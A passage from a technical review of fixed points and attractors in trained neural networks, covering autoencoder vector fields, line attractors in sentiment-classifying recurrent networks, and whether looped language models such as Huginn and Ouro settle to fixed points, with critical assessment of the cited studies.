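This matters for the paper's main theoretical claim, that the arrows of the vector field follow the gradient of the log density of the codes. This gradient, called the score, points in the direction in which the data's density rises fastest. The link is well established for denoising autoencoders. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2014 that when the noise is small, the displacement is approximately the noise variance times the score. In the example above, the relation is exact. The noisy data have variance 50/49, so their score at z is −0.98z. Multiplying by the noise variance of 1/49 gives −0.02z, which is f(z) − z.

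Fumero and colleagues extend the claim to any autoencoder that contracts locally and approximates the data well. Their formal version requires that

- the codes have a smooth density;
- this density is concentrated on the fixed points of f;
- f is a contraction on a single convex region that contains all of its fixed points.

The third condition allows only one fixed point, so the second condition forces all the data to share a single code, which contradicts the first. The proof is also meant to show only that the arrow and the score point less than 90 degrees apart, which is much weaker than the proportionality in the informal statement. The general claim is better treated as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

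One measurement suggests that the arrows are not exactly the gradient of any function. A gradient has a symmetric Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are all real. *Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning* (2026) reports the eigenvalues of the decode-encode map at many real codes of a model trained on physical fields. Some have an imaginary part, so the Jacobian is not symmetric and the map partly rotates deviations.

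### Counting attractors

Fumero and colleagues tested how attractors depend on code size by training 30 convolutional autoencoders, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers, on CIFAR, MNIST and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They iterated each network from its training images until the squared length of a step fell below 10⁻⁶ or the network had made 3,000 passes. They then decoded each endpoint and measured its "memorisation coefficient", the cosine similarity between the decoded image and the closest training image.

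Networks with codes of 2 to 16 numbers scored highest on memorisation and reconstructed test images worst. With larger codes, test error fell and the decoded endpoints resembled training images less. The endpoints also became more varied, with more directions needed to account for 90% of their variance. Fumero and colleagues attribute the memorisation in the small-code networks to too much regularisation rather than overfitting.

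"Memorisation" is a much weaker claim here than in the experiments on exact storage. A narrow code forces the decoder to produce typical images, and a typical digit is likely to resemble at least one of the 60,000 in MNIST whether or not the network has stored it. Comparing the endpoints with unseen images too would show how much of the similarity is specific to the training set. The paper also reports an experiment closer to the earlier results, in which the code was fixed at 128 numbers and networks trained on fewer images had endpoints that more closely resembled training images.

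Fumero and colleagues also followed one MNIST network with a 128-number code through training. At several points they iterated it from training images, test images and samples of noise, 5,000 of each. At first every start led to the same attractor. The number of distinct endpoints then grew, and for training and test images it levelled off when the test error did. The number grew more slowly for noise, but the endpoints from noise came to resemble those from training images.

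The growth may be partly an artefact of the counting method, which treats two endpoints as the same attractor only if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.99. If f(z) = 0.98z again, but the code has 128 numbers, every state moves straight towards 0 without changing direction, and the iteration stops when the state is still about 0.05 away. Starting states drawn from random noise are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the method would count 5,000 attractors where there is only one.

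Better reconstruction makes this problem worse because it shortens the steps. If f(z) = 0.999z, every code with norm below 1 passes the stopping test immediately. We should therefore expect the count to rise as a network learns to copy its input, whether it is forming new attractors or only slow points. Measuring the eigenvalues at the endpoints, and both the distances and the angles between endpoints, would distinguish new attractors from slow points.

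The evidence of real attractors is better for a network with a two-dimensional latent space, whose vector field can be plotted in full. The field vanishes at several separate points where the data are dense. Fumero and colleagues also used the Jacobian at each endpoint to predict how many passes a starting point would need to reach it, and the predictions correlated with the actual numbers at 0.67.

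The same method gives less clear results outside autoencoders. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 are vision models that have only an encoder, so Fumero and colleagues paired them with decoders that other researchers had trained. Over 300 passes, the steps in latent space shrank at first but stopped shrinking after about 150 passes. The codes stayed bounded. This is compatible with a cycle or with movement inside an attracting region, but it isn't convergence to a fixed point.

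### How the vector field develops in autoencoders of the Ising model

In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained autoencoders on data from the Ising model, whose structure physicists understand well. The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Its magnetisation measures the imbalance between up and down spins. Weinmann and Klopotek used 300,000 grids of 16 by 16 spins and varied the settings over 972 runs, all without weight decay.

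For one run with an eight-number code, they fed validation grids through the network 20 times in a row at six stages of training. Before training, a single pass sent all grids to what appeared to be one fixed point. This agrees with the MNIST result and with the proof by Berlyand and colleagues, although these networks have biases and don't meet the proof's exact conditions.

After 68 training steps, the codes moved along one dimension, ordered by magnetisation but drifting towards higher values. After 681 steps, one pass brought them onto a line, along which the codes of the most strongly magnetised grids hardly moved. From step 1,000, the codes spread into a second dimension as the network began to reproduce smaller groups of aligned spins. By step 100,000, some paths had formed loops.

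The line at step 681 resembles a line attractor that stores magnetisation, with a slow drift along it. Weinmann and Klopotek also suggest that strongly magnetised grids lie near a stable attractor late in training, because their codes stay close to where they start. Twenty passes are too few to establish this. Under f(z) = 0.98z, a code still has two thirds of its original size after 20 passes, so the code of a grid that the network copies well will stay close to its starting point over 20 passes whether or not an attractor is nearby.

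Iteration did reveal an ordering that the reconstruction error alone would not have shown. Between about 100 and 1,000 training steps, grids with similar magnetisation had similar codes, and this ordering survived repeated passes. It then weakened as the network learned finer detail, and the error in magnetisation rose again. The ordering persisted in a run with a 64-number code, which suggests that the smaller network lost it for lack of room. However, the researchers knew to look for magnetisation. With the vector field alone, they would have seen a line but not known what it represented.

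### Attractors recovered from noise

Attractors would be most useful as a summary of the weights if one could find them without data. Fumero and colleagues tried this on the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, which compresses images into codes before the diffusion model works on them. They started from 4,096 samples of random noise, as many as there are values in a code, and iterated until the squared change between passes fell below 10⁻⁵ or they reached 500 passes.

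They then used combinations of the 4,096 endpoints to approximate the codes of real images. They took 500 test images from each of six collections, including satellite pictures and medical slides, and an algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit chose a limited number of endpoints to combine for each code. The endpoints gave a lower error than the same number of random perpendicular vectors on all six collections. The result also held for the larger autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL.

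The decoded endpoints show geometric patterns and textures without recognisable objects, so this experiment recovered no training images. Iteration did turn noise into something with image-like structure. But random vectors are an easy baseline to beat because, unlike random noise, natural images are mostly smooth. A more informative comparison would be with the smooth cosine waves that JPEG uses to compress photographs, which don't come from a neural network, or with the same noise after a single pass through the autoencoder. If one pass did as well as 500, the attractors would add nothing to what the encoder and decoder already show.

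Fumero and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for regarding attractors as a dictionary of the data. They bound the reconstruction error of an image by the sum of two terms: the squared error of replacing the image with the decoded version of its nearest attractor, and a multiple of the squared distance from its code to that attractor. The bound as stated is missing a factor of 2, since the square of a sum can be twice the sum of the squares. With that factor, it holds for any set of codes, including the averages of clusters of training codes, so it gives no reason to prefer attractors.

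### Detecting unfamiliar images

The strongest practical result concerns inputs unlike the training data. Fumero and colleagues used a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs. They iterated it from 2,000 training images to get a reference set of attractors. The steps shrank roughly exponentially and the codes stayed bounded. To score a new image, they iterated from its code and averaged the distance from each point on the path to the nearest reference attractor.

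The table compares this score with three simpler ones on four other image collections. The first number in each cell is the percentage of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet images, so lower is better. The second is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability, in percent, that the score ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random ImageNet image. Higher is better, and random guessing would give 50.

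| Score | SUN397 | Places365 | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of path to attractors | 29.6 / 91.2 | 29.9 / 91.0 | 25.9 / 92.6 | 29.9 / 91.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 82.0 / 58.0 | 88.0 / 45.0 | 43.0 / 90.0 | 31.0 / 87.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100.0 / 42.6 | 100.0 / 32.4 | 34.5 / 89.4 | 86.4 / 68.6 |
| Reconstruction error | 91.8 / 49.5 | 91.6 / 50.9 | 98.4 / 49.1 | 99.2 / 23.6 |

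The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a code lies from the average training code, allowing for how much the codes vary in each direction. It performs almost as well as the attractor score on textures and iNaturalist, but much worse on SUN397 and Places365, two collections of scenes. Nearest neighbours may perform poorly because it averages the distance to the 2,000 nearest training codes, which blurs the local detail the method normally relies on. A score of 32.4 is well below chance, and reversing the ranking would give 67.6.

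It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the attractors. In the MNIST network, noise and real digits ended at increasingly similar attractors as training progressed, while their paths became easier to tell apart. An endpoint shows only which basin the path started in, but the path also includes the image's initial code, which contains all the information the encoder extracted from the image. Scoring each image by the distance from its initial code to the nearest attractor, and separately by the distance to the nearest training code, would show whether the iteration contributes anything.

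## Line attractors in recurrent networks trained to judge sentiment

Recurrent networks, unlike autoencoders, iterate in ordinary use. Researchers trained them to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and found slow points arranged along a line. The position of the network's state on that line records the balance of positive and negative words so far. This is one of the clearest cases in which an attractor helps explain what a trained network computes.

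### How to find slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the search that most of this work uses. Running a network until it settles finds attractors but misses saddle points, which attract states along some directions and repel them along others. Their method finds both:

1. Run the trained network on typical inputs and record a sample of the states it visits.
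2. Hold the input x constant, usually at zero, and define q(h) = ‖F(h, x) − h‖², the squared size of the change that one more update would make to state h.
3. Starting from each recorded state, adjust h to make q as small as possible, leaving the weights alone.
4. Keep the points where q falls below a chosen threshold, whether they are exact fixed points or slow points.
5. Compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each point.

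Step 3 changes the state directly instead of running the network, so it can reach unstable fixed points. For tanh(2x), minimising q starting from x = 0.1 leads to the unstable fixed point at 0 instead of the attractor.

One of Sussillo and Barak's test cases was a 1,000-unit network with three memory bits. Brief pulses set each bit to +1 or −1, and the network had to hold the values until the next pulse. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened a pulse that flips one bit. As the pulse grew stronger, the network's state passed closer to a saddle, and eventually it crossed to the other attractor.

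Another network had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could be any size. The trained network had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two exact fixed points, whereas an ideal solution would store the two values on a plane of attracting fixed points. Over 1,000 seconds without input, the state drifted along the sheet, but a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter.

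### A line that stores the verdict

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the search to plain ("vanilla") recurrent networks and to three kinds (LSTM, GRU and Update Gate RNN) with gates that control how much of the old state each update keeps. They trained each of the four kinds on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

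Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the states this LSTM visited while reading 1,000 test reviews. With the input at zero, the search found about 500 points where the mean squared change per unit was below 10⁻⁸. At that speed, a typical unit would change by less than 0.02 over an average Yelp review of about 175 words. The points lay along a curve whose main direction matched the readout weights, which turn the state into a prediction. When the researchers started the network from states reached during real reviews and removed the input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

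The Jacobian at these points had one eigenvalue very close to 1, as a line attractor requires. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a mode, an independent pattern of activity that shrinks to a fraction |λ|ᵏ of its original size after k words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report each mode's time constant, τ = 1/|ln|λ||, which is the number of words it takes to fall to about 37%. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, so its eigenvalue was about 0.999. In that mode, a word at the start of a 175-word review keeps about 84% of its effect until the end. The next two modes, with time constants of about 100 words, would keep about 17%, and the rest fade even faster.

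Each word pushes the state in some direction, and the slow mode keeps only part of that push. If the push is p, the part that remains k words later is

λᵏ (ℓ · p) r,

where r, the right eigenvector, is the direction in which the network stores the effect, and ℓ, the left eigenvector, determines how much of the push it stores. In the sentiment networks, r pointed along the line. The product ℓ · p had one sign for words like "great", the opposite sign for words like "horrible", and was close to zero for neutral words.

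The two eigenvectors can differ a good deal. For example, the update (a, b) → (a + b/2, b/2) leaves every point on the a-axis fixed and has r = (1, 0) and ℓ = (1, 1). A push of (0, 1) is perpendicular to this line, but over the next few updates it turns into a displacement of (1, 0) along it. A push of (1, −1) starts out partly along the line but then decays to zero. How far a push first moves the state along the line is therefore a poor predictor of its lasting effect.

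### What the reduction preserves

If the line attractor were the whole mechanism, the network would add up a score for each word and ignore word order. A bag-of-words classifier does this, so its accuracy shows how much of the task can be solved this way. The table gives the test accuracies from the 2019 study, in percent.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
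| Vanilla RNN | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update Gate RNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

Counting comes within about 2.5 percentage points of the best recurrent network on Yelp and beats all four networks on IMDB. Summarizing what the networks do as counting therefore preserves most of their performance.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested a linear approximation of the LSTM, which predicted each next state from the Jacobians at the nearest slow point. The error at each step was about 10% of the length of the state. It would help to know the error from predicting no change, since many words barely move the state. Over many steps the errors accumulated, the linearised LSTM's path diverged from the original's, and it classified reviews much less accurately. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than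 the LSTM, so the problem is the accumulated errors rather than linearity itself.

### "Not" and "extremely"

A fixed linear update can't handle a phrase like "not bad", because each word's contribution is independent of the words before it. The update would just add the effect of "bad" to the effect of "not". But the better networks use word order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of test reviews, and the accuracy of a GRU trained on Yelp fell by about 4%, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model.

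They found the missing mechanism by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next word. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" and, less obviously, "zero" and "worst". These modifiers push the state off the line. When neutral filler followed "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 words. This return is also good evidence that the line attracts nearby states, since the displacement occurs in normal reading and the network undoes it.

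While the state is off the line, the network responds to words differently. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximate a word's effect on the prediction as its usual effect plus a correction proportional to the state's displacement. Suppose "good" normally adds 1 and the correction just after "not" is −2, so that "not good" contributes −1. If the displacement shrinks by a fifth with each word and two neutral words separate "not" from "good", the correction is only about −1.3, and "good" contributes about −0.3. An approximation of this form with three directions of displacement captured 98% of the variation in the network's response to words after a modifier.

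Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the displacements, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. At these averages, only about 10% of even the slower component would remain after ten words, so the paper's description of a modifier's scope as lasting "tens of tokens" seems too long.

To test whether the network needs these directions, the researchers removed them from the state after every word. The network could still add up positive and negative words, but it no longer responded to modifiers, and its accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the text. Removing random directions had almost no effect, which is strong evidence that the damage came from losing these particular directions and not from disturbing the state in general.

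The network also gives extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. Early words count for more because the network's initial state is displaced from the line in much the same direction as its state after an intensifier. Removing this displacement reduced the number of correct answers on the test set by 68, or 0.17%. Words near the end count for more because part of a word's effect on the prediction fades over about 50 words, and the review ends before that has happened. Adding 50 filler words at the end removed this advantage, but reduced the number of correct answers by only 20.

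Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then used what they had learned to extend a bag-of-words model, adding 400 modifiers with fading effects and special treatment for the start and end of a review. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU, which closed about 90% of the gap. This is the best evidence that the explanation is nearly complete for the GRU. The explanation doesn't apply to the vanilla network, which showed no clear set of modifier directions and handled "not awful" much like "awful".

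### Do different networks find the same solution?

The 2019 sentiment study found similar lines in nearly all of its combinations of architecture and dataset, although the vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues made a much larger comparison on simpler tasks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks per task, varying the architecture, activation function, size, regularisation strength and random seed.

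To map the routes between fixed points in the three-bit memory task, they nudged the state away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached. The maps were very similar across architectures, although the states had different geometry. By a standard measure of geometric similarity, a trained network could be closer to an untrained network with the same activation function than to a trained network with a different one. In a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals, every architecture formed approximate line attractors. But the vanilla networks used a single mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while the gated networks spread the sum over many modes.

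The map comparison somewhat overstates the agreement because it left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, though these were fewer than 10% of the networks. The task also explains part of the similarity. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) reports that networks sorting text into N categories form attractors with N − 1 dimensions, which for two categories is a line. For ordered ratings, such as stars, the attractor has two dimensions, one for sentiment and one for its intensity. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), all the networks trained to remember a circular variable, such as an angle, had a continuous set of slow states.

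However, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that hold three bits in memory without fixed-point attractors. This suggests that ordinary training tends to produce the shared structure, even though the task doesn't require it.

### The input is never zero

The main objection to this method is that it looks for fixed points with the input held at zero, while a working network receives a new word at every step. Changing the input moves the state, but *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it can also move fixed points, resize their basins and make some disappear. For example, changing the update from tanh(2x) to tanh(2x + 1), which adds a constant input of 1, removes the negative attractor, and every state then converges to about 0.995. A looped language model with input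 injection avoids this problem because its prompt stays the same from pass to pass.

As a check, Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised around the average word vector instead of zero. The results didn't change, but the average was almost exactly zero and doesn't represent a typical word.

Zero input is a reasonable reference for a network that mostly adds up small pushes from each word, and holding the input at a real word would not obviously be better. In the linear approximation, repeating a positive word forever moves the state along the line until old pushes fade as fast as new ones are added. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, the state settles at a distance of 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 times the size of one push from where it started, much farther than a normal review would move it. Zero input is a less safe reference for networks whose inputs greatly rearrange the fixed points. For those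 networks, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) treats fixed points under constant input as only the first of three steps, the last of which is to study the effect of changing inputs.

Fixed points can guide a network's state even when they move. The Continuous Thought Machine classifies an image over a series of internal steps called ticks, and *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) finds a separate fixed point for each tick. For a given tick, restarts from random states all converged to the same point. In normal operation, the state follows the moving fixed point one tick behind. It was on average 5.9 units from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

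### Switching between linear models

Smith and colleagues offer a partial reply to the objection. The standard method gives a collection of slow points but no rule for choosing which one to linearise around as the state moves, and its errors build up if it has to predict more than one step. Their alternative is to train a second system alongside the recurrent network. At each step, a small helper network takes the current state and proposes a nearby slow point e. The second system then updates its own state a with the recurrent network's Jacobians at that point:

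aₜ = e + J_rec(e)(aₜ₋₁ − e) + J_inp(e) uₜ.

Here uₜ is the input, measured relative to its reference value, and J_rec and J_inp give the network's sensitivity to its state and to its input. Training rewards both systems for solving the task, and penalises proposed points that are not nearly fixed and differences between the two systems' states.

On the three-bit task and a signal-adding task, the second system followed whole trajectories with less error than the standard method made when predicting one step at a time from the true state. The slow points are still defined for a constant input, usually zero, so the result shows that such points can be enough to predict how a network responds to changing inputs. This addresses the most important part of the objection.

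However, the joint training can change the network it is meant to explain. On the three-bit task, the fixed points differed from those of an ordinary GRU, even when joint training started from a trained GRU's weights. On the signal-adding task, they changed little. Success with this method shows that a network can work by switching between linear systems, but not that a normally trained network does. Smith and colleagues didn't test the method on sentiment.

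Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) conclude in a recent survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, that trained recurrent networks rely on a small repertoire of point attractors, line attractors and saddles, and that this supports treating them as dynamical systems instead of black boxes. That is fair for the tasks researchers have examined closely, and the sentiment results are a strong example. But their claim that networks trained on the same task "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions" is too strong. Gated and vanilla networks add up evidence with different numbers of modes, only the gated ones learned to handle "not", and some networks store three bits without any fixed-point attractors.

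## Whether looped language models settle to fixed points

The prompt of a looped language model stays the same from pass to pass, so researchers can run the loop longer than usual and check whether the state stops changing. One group compared four released models and found that the state stops changing in three of them. There is less evidence that these states are attractors.

### Huginn and the paths its tokens take

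Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that they trained on 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers. Two opening layers turn the prompt into a set of vectors e, four middle layers form the block that repeats, and two closing layers turn the final state into a prediction. The state s starts as random noise, and each pass computes

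s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)).

At the start of each pass, a matrix combines the current state with the injected input e. With 32 passes, the eight layers unroll to a depth of 132 layers.

Geiping and colleagues compare this design to gradient descent, which must use the data at every step. If the data only set the starting point, the result would depend only on that starting point.

The researchers trained Huginn to predict the next token, without explicitly rewarding fixed points. For each batch of text, they drew the number of passes at random, with a mean of about 32 and an occasional much larger value. They backpropagated through only the last eight passes.

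The researchers ran the trained model for 128 passes and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. Many tokens approached a fixed point, but at different speeds, and the key words in a question were among the slowest. Other tokens, such as the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette, circled in what the researchers call orbits. A few, which they call sliders, drifted steadily in one direction. Restarting from different noise produced the same kinds of path.

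Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits may help with arithmetic and that a slider could count passes. These are guesses based on plots, since they didn't alter an orbit to see whether the answer changed. A plotted orbit may also be a slow spiral into a fixed point rather than a limit cycle. For example, if each pass rotates the state's deviation from the fixed point and multiplies its length by 0.99, 28% of the deviation remains after 128 passes.

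Blayney and colleagues counted how often such paths occur when Huginn is given the test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. With no instructions before the question, about 0.02% of tokens did not settle. With the long "persona" instructions that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, 0.14% of tokens did not settle, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. Orbits are therefore rare, and the published examples come from a prompt that makes them more common.

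The count is lenient, however. A token counts as settled if its state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its final state for at least 90% of the passes. That allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, so a small orbit counts as a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues chose the cut-offs by eye and warn that the percentages depend on them.

### Four models over 128 passes

Blayney and colleagues also compared Huginn with three other looped models. Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers. The retrofitted Llama is Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary language model that researchers converted into a looped one and trained further. Parcae is a family of models whose design limits how much of the old state each pass carries forward.

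| Model | Opening, repeated and closing layers | Passes in training | Input injection | Over 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5B | 2, 4, 2 | Random, mean 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama, 1B | 4, 6, 4 | Random, mean 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae, 770M | 6, 6, 6 | Random, mean 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro, 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | Drifts |

The last column summarises a test on 256 GSM8K problems. For each layer, the researchers measured the distance between its output on each pass and its output on the 128th pass. The distance fell quickly in three of the models, while Ouro's state kept drifting.

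This distance always reaches zero at pass 128, so the evidence is in the shape of the curve. If every pass adds the same vector, the distance falls in a straight line, with half of it left at pass 64. If the state has settled by pass 20, the curve is flat and close to zero from then on. Slow drift is harder to tell apart from settling. The map x + e^(−x) from the first section has no fixed point, but if it starts at 0, only about a seventh of the initial distance remains at pass 64.

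Ouro's steps also became small as the passes went on, so a test for shrinking steps could have counted it as converged.

The 128-pass test is also harder on Ouro than on the other models. It uses 32 times the average number of passes in Ouro's training, compared with 16 times for Parcae and four times for Huginn and the retrofitted Llama. Ouro's drift shows that it has not learned a process that can run indefinitely, but it doesn't show that anything goes wrong in the four passes it normally makes.

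*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (Prairie, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the released Parcae and Huginn models reach fixed points. The paper's first author helped create Parcae, so the result for that model is not fully independent confirmation.

### One fixed point for each layer

Even after the state at the end of each pass stops changing, the vectors still change from layer to layer within the pass. Suppose the block has two layers and the state is a single number. The first layer halves it and the second adds 3, so a full pass computes x/2 + 3, which has a fixed point at 6. During a pass the state goes from 6 to 3 and back to 6. If the loop instead starts at the second layer, its fixed point is 3, because adding 3 and then halving gives 3 again.

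Blayney and colleagues prove that if a full pass through a looped block of any number of layers leaves its input x unchanged, each layer's output is a fixed point of the loop that starts at the next layer. Applying the first layer to both sides of the equation stating that x is unchanged proves this for the first layer's output, and repeating the step proves it for the rest. The block therefore traces the same path through these fixed points on every pass. In their plots of the retrofitted Llama, the paths from successive passes lie on top of one another.

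These fixed points are the same attractor measured at different layers of the loop. If one of them is an attractor by the eigenvalue test, they all are, because the Jacobian for each starting layer is a product of the same matrices in a rotated order, and rotating the order doesn't change the eigenvalues. In the example, the slope is 1/2 from either starting point.

The repeating path also differs from Huginn's orbits, in which the state changes from the end of one pass to the end of the next.

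Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern changes from one pass to the next by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. Once the model settles and these inputs stop changing, each layer therefore attends to the same tokens in the same proportions on every pass, and each pass repeats the same stages of processing.

### What makes the state settle

To separate the effects of architecture and training, Blayney and colleagues built untrained 12-layer models. They used the normalisation schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, each with and without input injection, and averaged over five random initialisations. Most of the designs were stable with input injection, but none were stable without it.

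The exception was Ouro's scheme, which was unstable even with injection. It rescales the output of each attention and feed-forward part before adding it to the residual stream, and rescales the whole stream after every pass. Some pre-norm models with 16 repeated layers also oscillated despite injection.

Injection helps partly because it reduces how much of the old state survives each pass. For models that don't normalise the residual stream itself, the update can be written as

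x_(t+1) = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e).

The matrix A carries the old state forward, B brings in the prompt, and R is everything the nonlinear layers add. Without injection, the old state passes through unchanged, so A is the identity and its eigenvalues are all 1. With injection, A is a learned D × D matrix. If its entries start as independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, its spectral radius is about σ√D when D is large. Under Xavier initialisation, a common scheme, the radius is about 0.82, so the carried-over part of the state tends to fade.

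After training, the spectral radius of A was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models. It was 0.24 in Huginn.

These numbers are easy to mistake for the Jacobian test. The Jacobian of the whole update is A plus the derivative of R, and the second term can change the result completely:

- The map 0.5x + tanh(2x) has a linear part of 0.5, but its slope at 0 is 2.5, so 0 repels nearby states.
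- The map x − 0.5 tanh(x) has a linear part of 1, but its slope at 0 is 0.5, so 0 is an attractor.

A spectral radius below 1 for A is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an attractor. Blayney and colleagues call it a necessary condition, but it is necessary only in the simplified system without R. They also computed eigenvalues for the whole block in untrained pre-norm models and found that injection brought their absolute values below 1.

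The condition on A does prevent endless growth. In a pre-norm model, each layer works on a rescaled vector, which limits how much R can add. Suppose A halves the state's length and the other terms together add at most c. If the length starts above 2c, it shrinks towards that bound, and once it is below 2c it stays below. The state could still cycle within this region.

None of this strictly applies to Huginn, because it rescales its residual stream at every layer and so its update doesn't have the form of the equation. The figure of 0.24 describes one matrix inside Huginn and is weak evidence about whether the model's state settles.

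The best causal evidence comes from a small Parcae-style model with 140 million parameters. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number ρ, trained versions with ρ between 0.25 and 1, and ran them for up to 128 passes. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity (a measure of next-token prediction error) rose when the model ran beyond its training depths. In the stable versions, the length of the state and the perplexity stayed steady.

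The version with ρ = 1 also had injection, so injection alone was not enough in this experiment. Each pass in that version keeps all of the old state and adds the prompt's vector again. Unless the nonlinear layers cancel the addition, the state grows as it does under h → h + v in the first section.

### Fixed points without input injection

A looped model without input injection applies the same map for every prompt, so all prompts share one set of fixed points. The prompt sets only the starting state, and therefore which basin of attraction the model starts in.

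Labovich proves that, under a mild assumption, the fixed points are isolated from one another and countable for almost all choices of weights. A continuous set of fixed points, such as an exact line attractor, needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along it, and almost no choice of weights produces such an eigenvalue at any fixed point. If normalisation also keeps the state within a bounded region, there are finitely many fixed points.

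Convergence also affects training, because the effect of a small change in the starting state shrinks exponentially as the state approaches an attractor. If each pass halves the effect, about two ten-billionths of it remains after 32 passes. This leaves almost no training signal for changing the starting state so that it leads to a better fixed point.

The second result seems more important for language models. There are only countably many possible prompts, so a countable set of fixed points could in principle include a different one for each prompt. The theorem also rules out only an exact continuous memory, not a good approximation to one. An eigenvalue of 0.999 satisfies the theorem, yet it is close enough to 1 to produce the lines of slow points on which sentiment networks store their estimate of a text's sentiment.

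Labovich's experiments suggest that the problem matters in practice. Labovich trained small looped transformers to compute running sums of 32 bits, then tested them on sequences of 512. Every configuration without injection had 0% accuracy. Part of the difficulty is specific to this task, because a longer sequence changes the size of the state and therefore the set of fixed points. On chess and Sudoku, where the size stays the same, models without injection did better, but on the harder problems they never came close to the best accuracy of models with injection.

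The theorem suggests that convergence would not be much use to Ouro, because a model without injection can converge to fixed points that carry little information about the prompt. After four passes the state can still hold much of the prompt, but a fully settled state might have lost most of it. The theorem doesn't explain why Ouro drifts, since models without injection can still converge.

### How long individual tokens take

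The 128-pass distances are averages, so individual tokens may differ widely. Huang and colleagues set a 2% limit on relative change and recorded the pass at which each of Huginn's tokens met it. This convergence depth correlated only weakly with the token's position in the text (rank correlation 0.14).

With a tolerance of 2%, a later token can count as settled before the earlier tokens it attends to, if the unsettled ones have little influence on it. It can't be exactly at rest while they are still moving, because its input is still changing. This dependence might have suggested a stronger correlation.

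That tolerance also allows a lot of further movement. If each pass's step is 10% smaller than the last, the steps after a 2% step can add up to as much as 18%.

Huang and colleagues applied a much stricter test to small models of the Huginn type, using 304 passages of text and up to 1,024 passes. The relative change had to stay at or below 0.001% for eight passes in a row, and further checks ruled out cycles and slow drift. A model trained with a random number of passes, five on average, met the criterion on 191 passages. This is strong evidence of fixed points for those passages, but more than a third of the 304 failed at least one of the required runs. Where it converged, the model took a median of 114 passes, so it stops far short of its fixed point when it makes its usual five or so.

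Token-level results from another small model are consistent with these findings. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a Huginn-style model on 12.9 billion tokens of educational web text, with an average of eight passes through the loop. Logan compared the next-token probabilities after successive passes using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average divergence fell from 0.39 at pass 2 to 0.0005 at pass 8 and 0.0000085 at pass 16.

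Half of the tokens had settled by about pass 6, using a KL threshold of 0.001. A third were still changing at pass 7, 10% at pass 8 and 0.1% at pass 16. Spaces and line breaks settled first and content words last. The average change in the state shrank along with the change in the predictions, which is worth checking because predictions can stop changing before the state does.

### Recovery from disturbances

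A state that stays still for 100 passes is unlikely to be at a strongly repelling fixed point, because rounding errors would have moved it away. But it could be at a fixed point that neither attracts nor repels, which a perturbation test can distinguish from an attracting one.

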